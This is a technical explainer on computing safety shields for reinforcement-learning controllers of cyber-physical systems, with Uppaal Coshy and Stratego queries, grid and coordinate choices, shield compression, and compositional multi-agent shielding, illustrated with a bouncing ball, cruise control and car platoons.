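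However, sampling reduces the time per transition but not the number of cells, which is the same for both approaches. A grid with 900,000 cells in two dimensions has about 950 divisions per variable, and four variables with as many divisions would give 800 billion cells. The number of sample points per cell also grows with the dimension. *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* (2025) derives lower bounds on the size of any finite model with a given precision, so a better division into cells cannot remove the problem entirely.

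#### Cheaper sound transitions

Several techniques produce sound transitions with little more computation than sampling. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) covers *growth bounds*, which limit how far apart two trajectories from the same cell can drift. A program simulates only the centre of the cell and enlarges the result by the bound. In free flight, two balls whose velocities differ by d drift apart by 0.1·d in 0.1 s, so one simulation and a box 10% taller than the cell cover every state reachable from the cell in that time. Growth bounds normally require a known model and limits on its derivatives. A jump such as the bounce needs separate treatment because it can send neighbouring states in opposite directions.

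*Monotone* systems, such as the tank, are even easier because a higher state now never leads to a lower state later. The outcomes from the lowest state with the smallest step and the highest state with the largest step bound all the others, so two simulations per cell and action are enough for a proof. *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* (2026) also measures how much precision the grid loses. It builds a pessimistic finite model and an optimistic one, and the true safe region lies between their results. The gap was clearly visible in an example with only 20 × 14 cells. A model built for a chosen precision gave a proven controller that covers almost the whole safe region.

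The method in *Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems* (2026) also uses less memory. With $N$ divisions in each of $d$ dimensions, it stores on the order of $N^{d-1}$ integers instead of $N^d$ cells. For three variables with 1,000 divisions each, that is about a million integers instead of a billion cells. The graphics card's memory still limits the grid's resolution.

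Neither result applies to the ball, because a bounce turns the fastest fall into the fastest rise. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) computes similar bounds for reaching a target safely in nonlinear systems that move in discrete steps. The method finds a set of states from which a controller can succeed and, if there are finitely many actions, a set from which no controller can. A user can then tell whether the grid is too coarse or the task is impossible, which an empty shield alone does not show.

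#### Fewer cells

In 2024, Brorholt and colleagues reduced the number of cells by changing the coordinates. Their simplest example is a point that circles an obstacle. On a 4 × 4 grid, every cell is unsafe, even though circles outside the obstacle never touch it. The point's radius never changes, so if the grid uses angle and radius instead, only the cells that touch the obstacle are unsafe.

For the ball, they replaced the height with the energy 9.81p + v²/2, which stays constant in flight. This reduced the number of cells from 520,000 to 650, and the synthesis took 1.3 s. The 19 minutes they compare this with is the time for the grid with 3.6 million cells. At width 0.02, the 2023 method took between 2 and 11 minutes. When they used energy and height instead of energy and velocity, all cells became unsafe, because those two values do not determine whether the ball is rising or falling.

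The theorem also holds in the new coordinates, but the 2024 experiments still used sampled transitions. A sound version may now be practical for the ball. At 0.02 s per question, 650 cells and two actions would take less than half a minute. The larger cells would make the enclosures less precise, but dividing each cell into 100 pieces would increase the total to only about 45 minutes. These times are rough estimates. For a less familiar plant, finding suitable coordinates can be difficult.

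If several agents act together, it may be possible to compute a small shield for each agent instead of one for the whole system. *Personal Website of Astrid Horn Brorholt* summarises a 2025 paper that does this and uses a proof rule to show that the small shields together guarantee the overall safety property. In two case studies, this reduced the computation time from hours to seconds.

#### Guarantees from data

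A third approach still uses samples, but proves a lower bound on a controller's probability of success. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) builds a finite model whose transition probabilities are ranges rather than single numbers. It then proves a relation between this model and the real system, which guarantees that a controller succeeds in reality with at least the probability computed in the model.

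*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) computes shields for linear Markov decision processes (MDPs), a restricted class of random systems. The method uses one part of the data to enlarge the set of safe states and a separate part to certify it, so the shield is not tested on the data that produced it. The certificate guarantees that the system stays in the set at each step with probability at least 1 − ε.

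As with Tempest's shields, a small risk per step adds up over a long run. With ε = 0.001, a controller that makes 1,200 decisions in 120 s is guaranteed only a 30% chance of staying safe for the whole run. To match the bound from a million runs of the ball without a safety violation, ε would have to be about 4 in a billion.

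## Building a shield in Uppaal Coshy

For the 2023 experiments, the researchers had to write the sampling code for each plant by hand. Uppaal Coshy, which Brorholt and colleagues presented in August 2025, builds the cell game directly from a Uppaal model. The model may contain random choices, differential equations and calls to C code. One query produces a shield, and further queries can train and test a controller under it. The tool still finds transitions by simulation, so its shields need a statistical test, as the 2023 shields did.

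### The ball in twelve queries

The demonstration starts without a shield. Query 1 trains a player to minimise c, the number of hits:

```
strategy efficient = minE(c) [<=120] {} -> {v, p} : <> time>=120
```

The braces specify that the player can observe the continuous variables v and p and no discrete variables. The query does not penalise a lost ball, so the optimal strategy is never to hit it. Queries 2 to 4 confirm this. A plot of one run shows the ball coming to rest, the average number of hits in 100 runs is zero, and the ball stops in all 10,000 runs of query 4. The 99% confidence interval for the failure probability is 0.9995 to 1. This shows that the ball in this model can stop and that the test query detects it, which is useful later.

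Query 5 computes the shield:

```
strategy shield = acontrol: A[] !Ball.Stop
  { v[-13, 13]:1300, p[0, 11]:550, Ball.location }
```

The keyword `acontrol` stands for approximate control. The safety property follows it, and the braces describe the grid. The velocity range of 26 m/s has 1,300 divisions and the height range of 11 m has 550, so cells are 0.02 wide in both directions. `Ball.location` has two values, InAir and Stop, which gives 1300 × 550 × 2 = 1,430,000 cells. Half of these cells belong to Stop and are unsafe from the start.

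Query 6 saves the shield to a file. A separate program then compresses it, and query 7 loads the compressed version. Query 8 simulates a player that picks at random among the actions the shield allows. The player keeps the ball bouncing but hits it more often than necessary.

Query 9 is query 1 with `under compact_shield` added at the end, so the player now learns only from actions that the shield allows. Query 10 plots a run, and query 11 gives 34.6 ± 0.6 hits in 120 s. Brorholt's earlier player, which hit the ball only when its shield forced it to, needed about 69.

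Query 12 tests the finished player:

```
Pr[<=120;10000] (<> Ball.Stop) under shielded_efficient
```

None of the 10,000 runs failed, so the 99% confidence interval for the failure probability is 0 to 0.00053. These runs tested the player that somebody would actually use, whereas the 2023 tests used random players. However, the bound is 100 times weaker than one from a million runs.

The number 10,000 in the query matters because, according to Uppaal's *Confidence Intervals*, a query without a number of runs stops as soon as the interval is narrow enough. With the default settings and no failures, this happens after 72 runs, which is only enough to show that the failure probability is below 5% at 95% confidence. A user who wants 99% confidence has to change α separately, from 0.05 to 0.01.

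### How many cells

The 2023 method needed the same cell width in every dimension, but Coshy accepts a different number of divisions for each variable. The lower bound also determines where the cell borders are. For the tank example calculated by hand earlier, `level[1, 4]:6` gives the six cells that worked, with a border at 2.5, and `level[1, 4]:3` gives the three that led to an empty shield.

For the bouncing ball, Brorholt and colleagues found that coarser grids make the shield stricter, until no action counts as safe anywhere. An empty shield therefore usually means that the cells are too large. Halving the cell width in both dimensions quadruples the number of cells, so it is worth first checking for two causes that are easier to rule out, namely bounds that count as unsafe and a badly chosen value for a variable outside the grid.

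A non-empty shield may still be useless, because the model's initial state may lie outside the safe cells. Coshy doesn't check for this. A plot of the shield shows it immediately, but Coshy doesn't draw one, so the user has to make it from the saved file.

### How many samples

Two settings control the simulations. As in the 2023 prototype, n is the number of sample points per dimension of a cell. The new setting, m, is the number of times Coshy repeats the simulation from each point. The ball's shield used n = 3 and m = 1, which required about 13 million simulations for the cells in which the ball is in the air.

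Coshy also uses the sample points to decide which cells are initially unsafe. This is exact for a property such as "the ball is never in Stop", because every cell belongs to a single location. It also works for simple limits such as `water_level < 10`, because the points include the cell's corners when n is at least 2. But an unsafe set that is a narrow band or a small disc can lie between the points, and Coshy then wrongly counts the cell as safe.

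The repetitions matter for random behaviour. Detecting randomness automatically in general Uppaal models was difficult, so Coshy lets the simulator draw random values, whereas the 2023 prototype covered them systematically. This allows any distribution, including unbounded ones, but the simulations can miss rare outcomes.

The bouncing ball shows how easily sampling can miss the worst outcomes. Suppose all nine points of a cell lead to a bounce. The weakest twelfth of the bounces has β between 0.85 and 0.86. With m = 1, there is a 46% chance that none of the nine draws falls in this range. For a ball landing at 10 m/s, the difference between 0.85 and 0.86 changes the rebound speed by 0.1 m/s, or five cells. With m = 20, there are 180 draws, and the chance of missing the range is about one in six million. The hand-written 2023 prototype always used β = 0.85, so it always included the weakest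 bounce, which the automatic tool can miss. A user can restore the old behaviour by fixing β at 0.85 in the model used for synthesis and returning to the random value for the tests.

Too few repetitions produce a shield that allows too many actions, so the problem does not show up during synthesis. If two shields computed with different random seeds differ in many cells, m is too small. Another check is to raise n and m, which should barely change the shield if they are already large enough.

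All of this assumes an accurate simulator. Uppaal's *Options Menu* lists error bounds for the numerical integration, per step and per unit of time. These bounds should be much smaller than the cell width, because a small error near a border can put the ball in the wrong cell.

### What happens outside the bounds

The grid has to end somewhere, and simulations may leave it. Coshy sends all such simulations to one extra cell with no way back. The user chooses how the game treats this cell:

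- Coshy stops with an error as soon as a simulation reaches it. This is the default.
- The cell counts as safe.
- The cell counts as unsafe.
- Coshy takes samples outside the bounds and counts the cell as unsafe if any of them violates the safety property.

The default is a good choice for a first attempt, because the user learns from it that the bounds matter. They matter for the ball, since a ball dropped from 10 m is falling at 13.7 m/s by the fourteenth decision after the start, above the limit of 13 m/s.

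The shield in the demonstration counts states outside the grid as safe. In the game, a ball that leaves the grid therefore stays safe forever, although a real ball would come back after its next bounce. This setting is reasonable here because only fast or high balls leave the grid. Even after the weakest bounce, a ball that lands at 13 m/s rises to 6.2 m, well within the player's reach. With the same setting, a boiler accident in which the pressure rises above the upper bound would count as safe.

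If the outside counts as unsafe, the shield forbids hitting a ball that is already fast, and no strategy can guarantee safety from a start at 10 m. The automatic option gives the same strict result, because it treats the outside as unsafe if even one sample violates the property. One such sample is a ball in the location Stop at a height of 22 m and a speed of 26 m/s, although no real run reaches that state.

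The treatment is not part of the query's text, so anyone who publishes a shield should state it separately.

### Variables left out of the grid

Every extra variable multiplies the number of cells in the grid, so Coshy lets the user leave some out. A simulation still needs values for the omitted variables, and Coshy takes them from the model's initial state. The grid for the ball model omits the player's location, the clock x and the hit counter c. The player always acts from its initial location, Choose, and x is always 0 when it does. The hit counter does not affect safety.

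According to Uppaal's documentation, leaving out state variables "may produce an invalid strategy". In the ball model, this could make the shield either too strict or too permissive. If the user left out v, every simulation would start with the ball at rest. In the game, the ball would then sink to the ground from any height, whether or not the player hits it, and the shield would be empty. If the user left out `Ball.location`, every sampled ball would be in the air, so no sample would violate the property. Apart from any effect of the bounds, the shield would then allow every action in every state.

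The second mistake is much more dangerous, because the synthesis still succeeds. Simulating a player that exploits the freedom, such as one trained to avoid hits, immediately reveals the mistake. A plot in which all cells have the same colour is also suspicious.

The user can safely leave a variable out of the grid if it has the same value at every decision or only records performance. The user can test any other variable by changing its initial value and recomputing the shield. If the shield changes, the variable belongs in the grid.

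### Decisions at irregular times

The 2023 method assumed a fixed control period. Coshy instead continues each simulation until the controller next has a choice, so the period can vary. In one variant of the ball model, the player waits a random time between 0.05 and 0.1 s after each decision. This variant required changing only the player's guard, and its shield differs slightly from the original.

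The repetitions have to cover the random waiting time as well. With m = 1, Coshy tries only one waiting time from each point. Long gaps between decisions also make it more important that the model cannot leave its error location.

### Results for four models

Brorholt and colleagues tested Coshy on the ball and three other models. The boost converter is the voltage circuit from the 2023 experiments. The random walk is the walker from the earlier example, who can also take slow steps that cost less than fast ones. The water tank has discrete levels and an outflow that varies periodically, and a pump must keep it from overflowing or running dry.

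| Model | n | m | Cells | Synthesis | Regions after reduction | Time for reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 3 | 1 | 1,430,000 | 218 s | 2,972 | 53 s |
| Boost converter | 3 | 20 | 136,800 | 1,430 s | 571 | 21 s |
| Random walk | 4 | 20 | 40,000 | 82 s | 60 | 1.5 s |
| Water tank | 3 | 1 | 168 | 0.1 s | 24 | 0.1 s |

Computing time depends on more than the number of cells. The converter has a tenth as many cells as the ball but took more than six times as long. That is about 10 ms per cell, compared with 0.15 ms for the ball, and the 20 repetitions explain much of the difference. The researchers chose m = 20 for the two models in which the outcome of an action varies a lot. The tank is deterministic, so repetitions would add nothing.

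They found no unsafe run for any of the four shields. The caption of their table gives a safety of at least 99.47%, with 99% confidence, but the text mentions 10,000 runs, which would give 99.947%. Either the caption is missing a digit or the shields in the table had only 1,000 runs each, for which 99.47% would be correct. Query 12 has the right bound for 10,000 runs, but it tests the trained player, not the shield alone.

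### Merging cells into regions

A table with 1.4 million entries is awkward to use on a small embedded processor, and most of it is redundant because neighbouring cells usually allow the same actions. Coshy's CAAP algorithm (Coarsify Axis-Aligned Partitionings) merges cells into larger boxes called regions. The compressed shield allows exactly the same actions in every state as the original, so compression does not affect safety.

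CAAP starts with the lowest cell that it has not yet covered and tries to extend it upwards, one grid line at a time, in a randomly chosen dimension. An extension is legal if it meets three rules:

1. All cells in the new region allow the same set of actions.
2. The region does not overlap a region that CAAP has already finished.
3. The region does not cut an old region in such a way that the remainder is no longer a single box.

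If an extension breaks rule 1 or 2, CAAP undoes it and stops extending in that dimension. If it breaks rule 3, CAAP first tries to extend further and cover the old region completely. Once there is no dimension left to extend in, the region is final and CAAP moves on to the next uncovered cell.

In the hand-computed tank, CAAP would start at [1, 1.5), where only "on" is safe, and extend the region to 2.5. It would stop there under rule 1, because the next cell allows only "off". The three "off" cells form the other region, so the whole shield reduces to testing whether the level is below 2.5.

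Rule 3 has no effect on a fresh grid, where every old region is a single cell. But if CAAP runs again on its own output without this rule, a new region could split an old one in two, and the total number of regions could grow.

CAAP's output is converted into a decision tree so that the controller can quickly find the region for its current state. Each inner node compares one variable with a constant, and each leaf holds a set of actions. A tree cannot always reproduce the regions exactly, because its first test divides the whole space and may cut some of them in two. The program that builds the tree searches for tests that cut few regions and leave about half of them on each side. For the ball's 2,972 regions, a perfectly balanced tree would need at most 12 comparisons.

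The algorithm is greedy and makes random choices, so it does not find the smallest possible set of regions, and two runs can give different results. Repeating it on the new tree reduces the set a little further, but most of the reduction comes from the first pass, and the size settles after a few more.

### Better coordinates

Merging happens after the synthesis, so it doesn't save any simulations. A change of coordinates does. The 2024 method, which replaces the ball's height with its energy, also works in Coshy, but the user has to build it into the model. This takes two functions, one that computes the energy e from p and v and one that converts back. The model calls the second function just after the player has chosen an action, so that the simulation runs in ordinary coordinates, and the first one just before the player's next choice. The query then becomes

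```
strategy safe = acontrol: A[] !Ball.Stop
  { e[0, 100]:25, v[-13, 13]:26, Ball.location }
```

This grid has 1,300 cells instead of 1,430,000. (The 2024 version had 650 because it did not count the location Stop separately.) Synthesis took 5 s instead of 218 s, and CAAP reduced the result to 79 regions. Brorholt and colleagues give no failure estimate for this small shield, so a user should repeat query 12 with the shield in place.

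Some of the new cells contain impossible states, such as e = 2 and v = 12, which would put the ball 7 m underground. Simulations from these states can only make the shield stricter.

The 2024 paper tested the method on three models. In each case it also converted the shield into a decision tree, using an earlier reduction technique:

| Model | Cells, original | Cells, transformed | Time, original | Time, transformed | Tree nodes, original | Tree nodes, transformed |
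|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 176,400 | 27,300 | 161 s | 10 s | 4,913 | 544 |
| Bouncing ball | 520,000 | 650 | 19 min (for a finer grid) | 1.3 s | 940 | 49 |
| Cart-pole | 900 | 400 | 0.5 s | 0.2 s | 99 | 32 |

The researchers chose the grid sizes by eye so that the plots of the two shields looked similar. The exact reductions therefore depend on their judgement, but a factor of 800 is too large to be explained by it.

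#### Satellite

The satellite circles a centre. Every 0.05 time units, the controller chooses whether to let it fly ahead, increase its distance from the centre by 1%, or reduce that distance by 1%. The satellite has to avoid several round obstacles and stay within a distance of 2 from the centre. With angle and radius as coordinates, it follows a straight line along the grid when it flies ahead.

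The saving is smaller than for the ball because the obstacles have "tails", regions from which the satellite can no longer avoid a collision by flying ahead. These need a fine grid in either coordinate system. The transformed shield is also more precise. In the original coordinates, the grid marks a wide ring around the central obstacle as unsafe, although flying ahead is safe there.

The extra precision seems to help the learned controller, which earns a reward for each destination it visits. Brorholt and colleagues report a score of 1.12 without a shield, 0.79 with the original shield and 1.50 with the transformed one. An overly strict shield can evidently lead to a lower score than no shield, at least in this one comparison.

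#### Cart-pole, without a known invariant

The researchers knew a quantity that stays constant for the ball and the satellite, but not for the cart-pole. In this problem, a controller balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force. It can change direction every 0.02 s and must keep the pole within 0.2095 radians (12°) of upright. The shield needs only the pole's angle θ and angular velocity ω, because the cart's position doesn't affect whether the pole stays within this limit.

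On a grid of 20 × 20 cells, the usual elimination removes every cell. The researchers therefore stopped it after three rounds. The remaining cells guarantee safety for only three steps, but their outline already resembles the border of the true shield. At each angle they took the midpoint between the upper and lower borders, and they fitted a cubic polynomial through these midpoints:

$$q(\theta) = -141.6953\,\theta^3 - 4.5508\,\theta.$$

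The new coordinates are θ and ω − q(θ), the distance from this curve. In these coordinates the borders are nearly horizontal, and 20 × 20 cells are enough for a complete shield. (The paper gives the range of θ as ±2.095, but this is probably a misplaced decimal point, since at θ = 2 the polynomial would be below −1,000.)

The time saved is a quarter of a second, so the cart-pole example is interesting mainly for its method, in which the researchers used an unusable coarse grid to find a good coordinate system. It is not yet known whether this works for other plants. The cart-pole problem had only two dimensions, so the researchers could plot the border and see that a simple curve could follow it. They planned to turn the steps into a general method.

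### Releases and later work

According to Uppaal's changelog, the first Coshy prototype dates from 4 July 2025, seven weeks before Brorholt and colleagues posted the extended paper. The short version appeared at the Reachability Problems conference the same year. Uppaal's download page doesn't list what changed in the second build. Uppaal's developers still call Coshy a prototype and say its result "approximates a safety strategy".

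The 2025 paper also lists several missing features. CAAP was still a standalone program, and the authors wanted to integrate it, add plots of the shield to the user interface, and return to systematic sampling for common kinds of randomness. They also thought an explanation of why a state counts as unsafe would help with debugging. Such an explanation would be useful when a shield turns out to be empty.

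Brorholt's doctoral thesis, *Scalable Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-physical Systems*, has since appeared as a preprint and includes the tool. In the group's next paper on shields, *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) address a different problem, in which the possible transitions of a finite model are known but their probabilities are not. While the controller explores, their method estimates the probabilities and recomputes the shield as the estimates improve, so a shield that is too cautious at first can become more permissive during training.

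## Learning a good controller within the safe actions

A shield only determines which actions are allowed. Uppaal Stratego uses reinforcement learning to choose among them, guided by a cost function that the modeller defines.

### How Stratego learns

Stratego trains on simulated runs of the model because a real machine often can't supply enough data, while an accurate model of it may already exist, as Jaeger, Jensen and colleagues (2019) explain in *Teaching Stratego to Play Ball*. Their methods improved on an older one that could get stuck in a local optimum (a strategy that beats all similar ones but isn't the best overall), according to Larsen (2019) in *Synthesis of Safe, Optimal and Compact Strategies for Stochastic Hybrid Games*.

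A continuous state space has infinitely many states, so Stratego divides it into boxes. For each box B and action a, it keeps a *Q-value* $Q_a(B)$, an estimate of the total future cost if the controller takes action a there and the best-looking actions afterwards. Training repeats three steps:

1. Simulate a run to its end, choosing actions at random. At first all actions are equally likely; later, those with low Q-values are more likely.
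2. Go through the run backwards and update the Q-value for each step.
3. Cut a box in two if the statistics suggest that its halves have different costs.

If action a led from box B to box B′ at cost c, the update is

$$Q_a(B) \leftarrow \Big(1-\frac1F\Big)\,Q_a(B) + \frac1F\Big(c + \min_{a'} Q_{a'}(B')\Big).$$

F counts the updates of this Q-value, up to a fixed maximum. Until F reaches the maximum, the Q-value is the plain average of all samples. After that, newer samples count more, which helps because the early ones come from a poor strategy. Updating Q-values backwards through a run carries a cost at the end to the beginning in a single pass. The finished strategy takes the action with the lowest Q-value in each state.

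Each action starts with one box that covers the whole space. For every variable, Stratego keeps one candidate cut and running statistics for both sides of it. These boxes are separate from the shield's grid. If the controller is trained under a shield, a badly placed cut can worsen its performance but cannot make it unsafe.

Jaeger and colleagues give an example with a single clock x, which starts at 0. The run ends once x exceeds 9. Until then, the controller repeatedly chooses between resetting x to 0 at no cost and keeping its value at a cost of 15. After each choice, x grows to a random value between its current value and 10, at a cost of 2 per unit of time. Choosing at random gives an average cost of 81.7. The learned strategy resets x when it is at most 4.8 and keeps its value otherwise, which gives an average cost of 48.16. Solving the example by hand gives a best threshold of 5 and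 a lowest possible average cost of 24 + 15 ln 5, or about 48.14.

Most models have no such exact solution to compare with. Jaeger and colleagues prove that, for runs of bounded length with continuous probabilities and costs, the bounds converge to the optimal cost as the boxes get smaller. But the theorem assumes exact ranges for the probabilities in each box, and Stratego has only samples. The theorem therefore supports cutting boxes into smaller ones, but it doesn't show how close a particular learned strategy is to the optimum.

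### Strategies inside other queries

Uppaal's collection of Stratego examples shows the effect of adding `under` to a learning query. A traveller must choose between a bike, a car and a train. The bike takes 42 to 45 minutes. The car usually takes 20 but has a 1 in 11 chance of getting stuck in traffic, and then the trip can take 140. The traveller wants to arrive within 60 minutes:

| Strategy | Mean travel time | Arrival within 60 minutes |
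|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 28 min | About 97% |
| Learned for speed only | 15.4 min | About 94% |
| Computed for punctuality only | 33 min | Proved |
| Learned for speed under the punctual strategy | 22.4 min | Above 99%, no late run found |

The strategy learned for speed alone takes the car and is late more often than choosing at random. The one learned under the punctual strategy mostly takes the train, with the bike as a fallback. Punctuality therefore adds 7 minutes on average, much less than it would with the punctual strategy alone.

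### Following a car without hitting it

The same page applies this sequence to adaptive cruise control, a case from 2015 that later papers reuse. A controlled car, Ego, follows another car, Front. Once a second, each car accelerates, brakes or keeps its speed. Ego chooses first, so Front can pick the response that is worst for Ego. A distance of 5 or less counts as a crash.

The model stores the distance in two forms. The game uses a whole-number version, updated once a second. Hybrid clocks track the exact distance and add it up over time as the cost D. These clocks never influence what the cars do, so the results of exhaustive verification remain valid.

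Simulations in the documentation show that the whole-number and exact versions agree at every full second, but the exact distance can be lower between seconds. If the accelerations are −2, 0 and 2, as in the platoon models based on this case, it can dip at most 0.5 below the lower of its values at the full seconds before and after. The whole-number distance is always at least 6 under the safe strategy, so with these accelerations the exact distance stays at 5.5 or more.

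If Ego drives at random, it crashes within 100 seconds with a probability of 85% to 86%. The next query computes the safe strategy:

`strategy safe = control: A[] distance > 5`

With this strategy in place, an `inf` query gives the smallest safe distance for each relative speed. When Ego is closing in on Front, this distance grows with the square of the relative speed, as a braking distance should. But the safe strategy also allows Ego to fall far behind or even drive backwards. The average distance is 138. The last step minimises D within the safe actions:

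`strategy safeFast = minE(D)[<=100]: <> time >= 100 under safe`

This reduces the average distance to 24. Relative speeds, which ranged from −22 to 30 under the safe strategy, now stay between −4 and 4. `safeFast` uses only actions that `safe` allows, so it is proved not to crash in the model. The average of 24 is an estimate, and nobody has proved that a safe controller couldn't drive closer.

*SOS* (2019) converts such strategies into small decision trees, using cruise control as the example. According to Larsen, the trees are about a hundred times smaller and still safe, because a leaf may contain only actions that are safe in every state it covers. Users can also simplify the shield before learning, which makes the controller even smaller, but it then has fewer actions to choose from and usually performs worse.

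### Penalties, corrections and restrictions

Instead of restricting the learner, the modeller can add a penalty for unsafe behaviour to the cost, or train without a shield and add one afterwards to correct unsafe actions. Brorholt and colleagues compared these options in 2023 on the random walk, the bouncing ball, cruise control, the boost converter and the oil pump. They used penalties of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 per safety violation during training, but left them out of the cost during evaluation. They trained each configuration ten times and tested every controller in 1,000 runs.

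Without a shield, higher penalties generally led to fewer violations but did not guarantee that there were none. With low penalties, the unshielded controllers had the lowest costs of all, but some of their runs were unsafe.

Even perfect learning would not close this gap, because a penalty still lets the controller trade some risk of failure for other gains. If the penalty is 1 for a hit and 1,000 for losing the ball, saving one hit is worth up to a 0.1% risk of losing the ball. Raising the penalty does not always help either. In later experiments with several agents, the researchers repeatedly doubled the penalty from 100 until safety began to get worse again, which happened above 1,600 for a line of cars and above 25,600 for a chemical plant.

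Both kinds of shield prevented violations, so the comparison between them is about cost. Pre-shielding, in which the shield is already active during training, did better overall. For cruise control, Brorholt and colleagues also tried to improve the post-shield. When it rejects an action, several safe ones may remain, and the choice among them can follow different rules:

| Controller | Cost | Corrections |
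|---|---|---|
| Post-shield, random safe action | 11,371 | 13.50 |
| Post-shield, fewest corrections | 11,791 | 11.43 |
| Post-shield, lowest cost | 10,768 | 17.43 |
| Post-shield, the learned controller's next preference | 11,493 | 14.55 |
| Pre-shield | 6,912 | Not applicable |

(The paper prints the change for the learned controller's preference as −1.1%, but 11,493 is 1.1% above 11,371.)

The best rule saved 5%, while pre-shielding saved 39%, so the main problem must lie in the learned controller. The minimum in the update formula covers all actions available during training. Without a shield, these include unsafe actions, so a state's Q-value can be based on an action that the post-shield later forbids. The state then turns out to be worse than its Q-value. In cruise control, a controller trained this way may keep closing in on the car in front until the shield makes it brake. Under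 a pre-shield, the minimum covers only safe actions, so the Q-values match what the controller will be able to do.

In the extreme case of the ball, a player that hits only when its shield forces it to needs about twice as many hits as one that learned under a shield. This is probably because forced hits come late, when the ball has little speed left. Hitting a ball that is rising at v m/s adds at most 4v + 8 joules per kilogram to its energy. A hit at the top of its flight adds 8, and a hit at 5 m/s adds between 24 and 28.

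The table covers only controllers trained with a penalty of 10, which gave them little incentive to avoid danger. A higher penalty might narrow the gap. In the platoon experiment by Bloem and colleagues, training under the shield gave worse results than adding it afterwards. The 2023 evidence is broader, covering five plants with ten trainings per configuration, but it doesn't explain the earlier result. For a new plant, training both ways is worthwhile, since the same shield protects both controllers.

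### What a shield can hide or exclude

A controller under a sound shield passes every safety test even if it has learned nothing. For example, random driving under the safe cruise-control strategy never crashes, but it leaves an average distance of 138. Users can check whether a controller has learned anything useful by comparing its cost with that of random choices under the same shield. With a post-shield, they can also count how often the shield corrects the controller. A pre-shield allows the controller to choose only from safe actions, so there are no corrections to count. Because the controller never tries unsafe actions in training, it also doesn't learn to avoid them and may choose them if someone later removes the shield.

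The exact most permissive shield removes no strategy that is safe in the worst case, because such a strategy uses only permitted actions. It does remove strategies that accept a small risk, and these can perform better. An approximate shield may exclude more, as the satellite's low score under the coarse shield suggests. Restricting exploration can also help the learner. For the ball, Brorholt and colleagues found that the pre-shielded player learned a simpler strategy and converged faster because it never had to explore the unsafe states.

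Needing a model before training starts is a more serious limitation. Some methods make exploration safer without a model, but they don't give the same worst-case guarantee. Brorholt and colleagues reply that engineers can usually derive a model from first principles and represent what they don't know as probabilities. This is a good reply for Stratego, which needs the model for training anyway, but a weaker one for a controller that has to learn on the real machine. The adaptive shields of 2026 help such a controller only if the possible transitions are already known. If the model omits something the plant can do, the shield and the simulated training share the mistake, and tests on that model will not reveal it.

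### One shield per agent

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, so a single shield for many agents is usually too large to compute. In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) instead compute a small shield for each agent. Their main example is a line of ten cars in which the front car drives at random and a separate agent controls each of the other nine. Each agent sees its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them, which must stay between 0 and 200 m.

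Computing each car's shield separately fails at first because a car cannot stop the one behind from running into it. In the model, a collision brings both cars to a standstill, so the car that was hit cannot avoid the car in front if that car reverses. No local shield can therefore guarantee a safe gap.

The solution is *assume-guarantee reasoning*, in which each agent may rely on what others have already guaranteed. The last car has no car behind it, so its shield needs no assumption. The next car's shield may assume that the last car never hits it, because the last car's shield ensures this. The same reasoning applies to each car up to the front of the line.

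In general, let φ₁ to φₙ be the safety properties of the n agents. For agent i, the program first removes all behaviour that violates φ₁ to φᵢ₋₁ from the model. It then computes a shield for φᵢ that uses only what agent i can observe. An observation counts as safe only if every state that could produce it is safe. If a shield exists for each agent, together they guarantee all the properties. The first shield works whatever the other agents do. Once it is active, the behaviour removed from the model for the second shield cannot occur, and the same reasoning applies to each later shield. This order prevents circular arguments, in which two agents are each safe only if the other one is.

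The agents do not need to communicate while driving, and separate shields take much less time to compute than a single shared one. For three cars, the researchers stopped computing the shared shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. With the maximum gap reduced to 50 m, the shared shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. For ten cars and the full maximum gap of 200 m, they computed one shield in 6.5 seconds and used it for all nine agents. These guarantees apply to a model with finitely many states, so the difficulty of finding sound transitions for a continuous plant remains.

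#### Training in order

The shields also simplify learning. They prevent cars from being hit from behind, so each car's situation depends only on the cars in front of it. The agents can therefore learn one after another, starting with the car behind the front one, and each trains with the finished controllers of the cars ahead. Brorholt and colleagues call this *cascading learning*. If every training step finds a unique optimum, no agent's cost can be reduced without increasing another's. The total cost may still be higher than necessary, because each agent minimises only its own.

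The cost is the sum of all gaps over 100 seconds. Dividing it by the 900 observations gives the average gap:

| Controller for ten cars | Cost | Average gap | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices under the shields | 71,871 | 80 m | None |
| One learner for all cars, under the shields | Slightly below random | Nearly 80 m | None |
| Cascading learning under the shields | 26,435 | 29 m | None |
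| Best MAPPO controller, penalty only | 16,854 | At most 19 m | Possible |

The single learner is an example of a shield hiding a poor controller. It caused no crashes, but it had hardly learned anything, and more training did not help. MAPPO, a standard deep-learning method for several agents, produced the controller with the lowest cost, but Brorholt and colleagues found that its cars drove very close together, at the risk of a crash. Its results also varied widely between training runs, and many of its controllers had costs above 100,000 because of the penalties.

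The second case is a network of ten chemical production units that supply each other and two consumers. No tank may overflow, and the two tanks that serve the consumers must not run empty. Shields for those two tanks exist only if the other units' tanks are also guaranteed not to run empty, so the researchers extended this requirement to all ten units. Computing the shields took less than a second. Cascading learning reached a cost of 172, compared with 292 for a single learner and 291 for the best MAPPO controller. MAPPO again had no shield, so shielding did not raise the cost above that of this unshielded controller.

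#### Promises in both directions

The researchers wrote the guarantees by hand and describe finding them as an art. A fixed order can also be too restrictive. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) illustrates a related problem with two agents that each choose 0 or 1. Only the combination (1, 1) is unsafe, and (1, 0) earns the highest reward. If each agent may use only actions that are safe whatever the other does, both must always choose 0. If the second agent promises always to choose 0, the first may choose 1, which makes (1, 0) possible again.

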